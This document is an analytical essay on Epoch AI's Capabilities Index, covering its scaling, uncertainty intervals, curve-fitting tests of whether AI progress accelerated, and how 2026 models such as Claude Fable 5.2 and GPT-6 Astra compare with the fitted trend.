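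Epoch AI's index has no maximum score and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. METR, a research group, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of that time horizon.

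A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some results come from the developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards. These additions don't help if a company has trained its models to do well on particular benchmarks.

The mathematics version, Math-ECI, uses only the maths benchmarks from the general index. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 does as well on them as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for maths, 166 overall and 164 for software engineering. Because Epoch scales every version to the level of the general index, readers can use these figures to identify models that are unusually good at maths, but can't easily use them to tell whether AI as a whole has advanced faster in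 maths than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) adds that the scale reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people.

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 random resamples of the data. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress at the recent rate. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no intervals only because they define the scale.

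In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which can estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Epoch puts the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. For models stronger than GPT-4, the switch changed scores by only about one point on average.

Using a single number also means assuming that models differ mainly in one general ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuilt version of the index, scores models separately on four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Models may advance at different rates on each axis, so a bend in the combined index could come from a change in which abilities the benchmarks test.

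### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful attempt so far to test whether progress sped up. It uses four measures:

- The general ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line.
- A maths index that Epoch built for the study from individual questions in FrontierMath, MathArena, a mock version of the AIME contest and the hardest level of an older test called MATH.
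- An index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

The maths index uses the formula above, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 again set to 130 and 150. Epoch added a small penalty for extreme values, which keeps a few odd questions from getting huge discrimination values. For WeirdML, it first rescaled each accuracy to account for guessing and for tasks where the best possible score is below 100%. If guessing gets 20% on a task and the best possible score is 90%, a score of 55% becomes 50%.

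FrontierMath still had its faulty answers at the time. This probably did little harm to the maths index, because a question that every model is marked wrong on gets a very high difficulty and hardly affects any model's ability estimate. The general ECI is more vulnerable to such errors because it uses whole-benchmark scores. If faulty answers keep a strong model's score below 60%, the model looks weaker than it is.

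Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump, a new rate or both when reasoning models arrived |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | The data decide whether and when the rate changed |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
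| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate itself grows steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Ability becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always follow past data more closely, so Epoch compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them. For the general index, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again, until the data ran out. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the next six months. Epoch also checked the errors on the next model alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

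The choice of data points could affect the answer, so Epoch ran the analysis in four ways. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and one of them filled in the days between records along a straight line. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

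For the general index, the time horizon and maths, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so there was both a level shift and a change in slope.

There is strong evidence of some acceleration on these three measures, but weaker evidence for this exact shape, because several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure taken alone. Epoch AI ran trials that left out one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and counted a curve as close to the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of them. Epoch concludes that it can't pin down the growth rate. The choice of curve matters a lot for forecasts, because two straight lines describe a single speedup that is now over, whereas the quadratic and exponential curves keep accelerating.

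The split also relied on hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The piecewise method instead estimated the location of the bend from the data.

### Why WeirdML disagrees

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models no external tools and only five submissions, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

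A simpler explanation is that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of rate could easily go unnoticed. The result therefore doesn't refute the other three, although it does show that a model can improve on the main indexes without improving equally on an unfamiliar kind of task.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of maths and programming, where a program can mark the work. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way, and some later evidence supports this. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office. It reported that the best closed models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* with the two models that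 lead the ECI, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Research mathematics falls between these cases. A program can check a number or a Lean proof, but choosing a promising question or approach is closer to designing an experiment. Much of the maths index comes from contests, so the acceleration it shows is mostly on problems easier than those in research.

### The break of 2024, in points

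Epoch AI returned to the general index in September 2026 with more data. It fitted one line to the 10 non-reasoning models that had set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The line for non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises 14.

On 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini came out, the lines were at 132.6 and 137.3. The level shift of about 4.7 points equals nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts also measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls a jump substantial only if it equals at least ten years.

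The change of slope has mattered much more than the level shift. If the older line had continued, it would have reached about 146 by 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That model scored 174, which is 28 points higher. About 5 of those points come from the level shift, 17 from two years of faster progress, and 6 from Fable 5.2 scoring above the newer line.

### Recent releases against the line

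The next table compares four well-known releases with Epoch's line for reasoning models. The last column converts each release's difference from the line into time, at about 14 points a year.

| Model | Released | ECI | Line on that date | Difference | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 | 2 weeks |
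| GPT-6 Astra, first score | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | +0.7 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, later score | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | +3.7 | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 | 5 months |

GPT-5 falls on the trend line because the models before and after it score about as far from it as steady progress would predict, not because its score is defined as 150. All 13 models used to fit the line are within 2.2 points of it. The furthest from it is GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, which scored below the line.

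Claude Fable 5.2 is the only release here that looks like a jump. It is about 6 points above the fitted line, or five months ahead of it. Starting instead from o1-mini's 136.6 and adding 14 points a year gives 166.8 for Fable 5.2's release date, which makes its lead about 7 points, or half a year. That estimate is less reliable because it depends on a single model, and it is larger because o1-mini was slightly below the fitted line.

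Even that figure compares scores from two different fits. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a model's score can change when results for other models come in. In mid-September it scored Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and by 23 October those scores were 169 and 166. The line uses data from 1 September. If it should also move up by two or three points, Fable 5.2 is only three or four points above it, or about three months of progress.

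A safer comparison uses only November's scores, which avoids mixing two fits. Fable 5.2 scored 174, and Astra, released a little over nine weeks earlier, scored 169. At the usual rate, the record would have risen by about 2.5 points in that time, so Fable 5.2 was about 2.5 points higher than expected, equal to about two months of progress. However, this comparison starts from Astra, which may already have been ahead of the trend.

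So Fable 5.2 was between two and six months early. Epoch AI calculated a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. The upper limit for 9 November is 173.9, so a rounded score of 174 is right at the edge. About one new record in 20 should land above the range even if the trend has not changed. Epoch AI says that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but calls Fable 5.2's score "just one data point".

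### A line through thirteen models

A few early scores have a large effect on the older trend. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model clearly beat it until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 almost a year later. Over the next twelve months, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The "6 points a year" therefore averages a year of almost no progress with a year of progress nearly as fast as in the reasoning era.

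So progress may instead have sped up in early 2024, before any reasoning model was public. A single line from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 rises by about 16 points a year, and every model that set an overall record in between is within 4 points of it. This is a rough check rather than a cross-validated fit, and two lines fit the data after September 2024 more closely. But it makes the date of the break less certain than it looks on a chart with two coloured lines.

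The flat year may not be real either. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and a version released three months later scored 121.9. If GPT-4's true ability was close to 121.9, the non-reasoning models gained about 8 points a year, and the acceleration in 2024 was smaller.

For the newer line, whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends too heavily on the choice of endpoints. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. If the line instead starts at o1 and is split at GPT-5 Pro, the rate doubles from 9 points a year before the split to 18 after it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro came out two months apart, and their scores differ by 0.3 points.

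Using only record-setting models adds another distortion. The record stayed at 162.5 from June until September 2026, while the trend line rose to 165.2. Astra's first score of 166 raised the record by 3.5 points in one step, but 2.7 points of that only brought the record back to the trend line.

**What counts as a reasoning model.** Epoch classes every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, with seven listed exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. It acknowledges that the division isn't clean. Around the same time, companies let models use more computation per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and began training models to write out their reasoning. The data show that the rate changed around then, but they can't separate the effects of these changes.

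The cut-off also excludes later non-reasoning models. Kimi K2, released in July 2025 before Moonshot's separate "Thinking" version, scored 140.6. That would have been a record for a non-reasoning model, about 3 points above the old trend line. Including such models would make the older trend steeper and reduce the difference between the two slopes, 14 and 6.

### Saturated benchmarks

The item response model removes the distortion near 0% and 100% only if the scores there are accurate. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, an increase from 20 to 21 correct answers out of 41 corresponds to 0.1 units of ability when a = 1, while an increase from 39 to 40 corresponds to 0.7 units. A lucky guess or a server error therefore has seven times as much effect when the test is nearly saturated. For a perfect score like GPT-6.1 Sol's, the formula alone sets no upper limit on ability, so the estimate has to come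 from harder benchmarks or from the penalty on extreme values.

Epoch reduces this problem by requiring at least two scores between 5% and 95% for a domain index such as Math-ECI. Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 is outside that range, so its record of 170 in maths depends heavily on the other tests it still found hard. A new hard benchmark could change that figure considerably.

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares two ways of building a test with 1,000 questions. Equally hard questions give precise measurements over a narrow range of ability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range but give noisier results, because few of them help measure any one model. ECI covers a wide range by combining 41 benchmarks. At the top of that range, where forecasters most want to know about jumps, only the hardest few benchmarks still distinguish between models.

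### Paying for a higher score

A model can also score higher on the index because more money was spent on computation for each answer. Five of the 13 models on the newer line are OpenAI's "Pro" settings. o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro scored less than half a point above the ordinary versions, but the difference was about 2 points for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro and 3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Over the year from o3 to GPT-5.5, the ordinary models gained about 11 points, while the gain from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro was 14. Some of the steady 14 points a year therefore comes from higher spending on computation.

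Fable 5.2 may have benefited in the same way. It also leads a rival composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the index and produced almost four times as much text as the median model. Nobody has published an ECI for Fable 5.2 with its output held to the median length, so it is hard to say how much of its lead comes from better reasoning and how much from more reasoning.

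On the rival index, Astra's performance was similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's, with fewer tokens but a higher total cost, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On Epoch's index in September, Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol, more than three months of progress. Both indexes average over many tests, but this step between generations was a sizeable gain on Epoch's index and almost nothing on the other.

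### When a model really arrived

Trend lines use release dates, and companies often have a model for months before they release it. Partners received a preview of Fable 5's parent model in late March 2026. If that preview was as good as the June release, dating Fable 5 from March puts it more than 3 points above the line instead of half a point. An internal version of Astra was solving open problems by 1 August, and dating Astra from then puts its first score 2 points above the line instead of 0.7.

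A constant delay between the end of training and release would move the whole line to the right without changing its slope, but a changing delay would distort the trend. If companies start holding back their best models for safety testing, progress will appear to slow. When they release those models, or when competition shortens the wait, it will appear to jump. Companies could fix most of this by publishing the date training ended along with each score.

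Anthropic has an internal version of ECI that might help. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. But its scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores because the two versions share few benchmarks.

### Steady, accelerating or broken by jumps

The evidence for steady recent progress is strongest for the period from September 2024 to the summer of 2026. Epoch AI describes the frontier as advancing linearly in those two years, and the scores of the 13 models support this. They also fit Elliot Glazer's "long arc of scaling", although the two models he considers exceptions to it, o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, don't stand out on the general index. o3 was only 1.4 points above the trend line, and Sol was 2 points below it. Glazer was talking about mathematics, where Sol may well have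 been stronger than its general score suggests.

Acceleration better describes the longer record, from 2023 onwards, and the April study supports it on three of four measures. It is unclear whether the rate of progress rose once, with reasoning models, or has been rising gradually throughout. Fable 5.2 is some evidence for a gradual rise. If AI systems are beginning to speed up AI research, we would expect scores above a straight trend line, and more of them should follow.

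People who see jumps rely mostly on their experience of using the models. *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called Fable 5 a step change comparable to Claude 4.5 the previous November. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put Astra in a new class of models that can do an engineer's whole job. Fable 5 scored 5 points higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier, so users of Anthropic's models did see a sudden improvement. But a jump for one company's users can be ordinary progress for the field. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 points below the trend line when it appeared.

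An important jump can also fail to show up in an index. If a model becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised for a day, its benchmark scores may rise by only a few points while the number of things people can use it for multiplies. Similarly, if many open problems are about equally hard, a small gain in ability could let models solve many of them at once. Smooth progress on the ECI is therefore much weaker evidence against a sudden change in how many theorems models prove than against a sudden change in general ability.

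The next few records should help to explain Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend line reaches 174 in about mid-April 2027, so if no model beats that score before then, November's lead over the trend will have been temporary. The line reaches 177 by 1 July 2027. A record of about 183 on that date would fit a level shift of 6 points, and one well above that would suggest a faster rate of improvement, provided that Epoch reruns the older models on the same scale.
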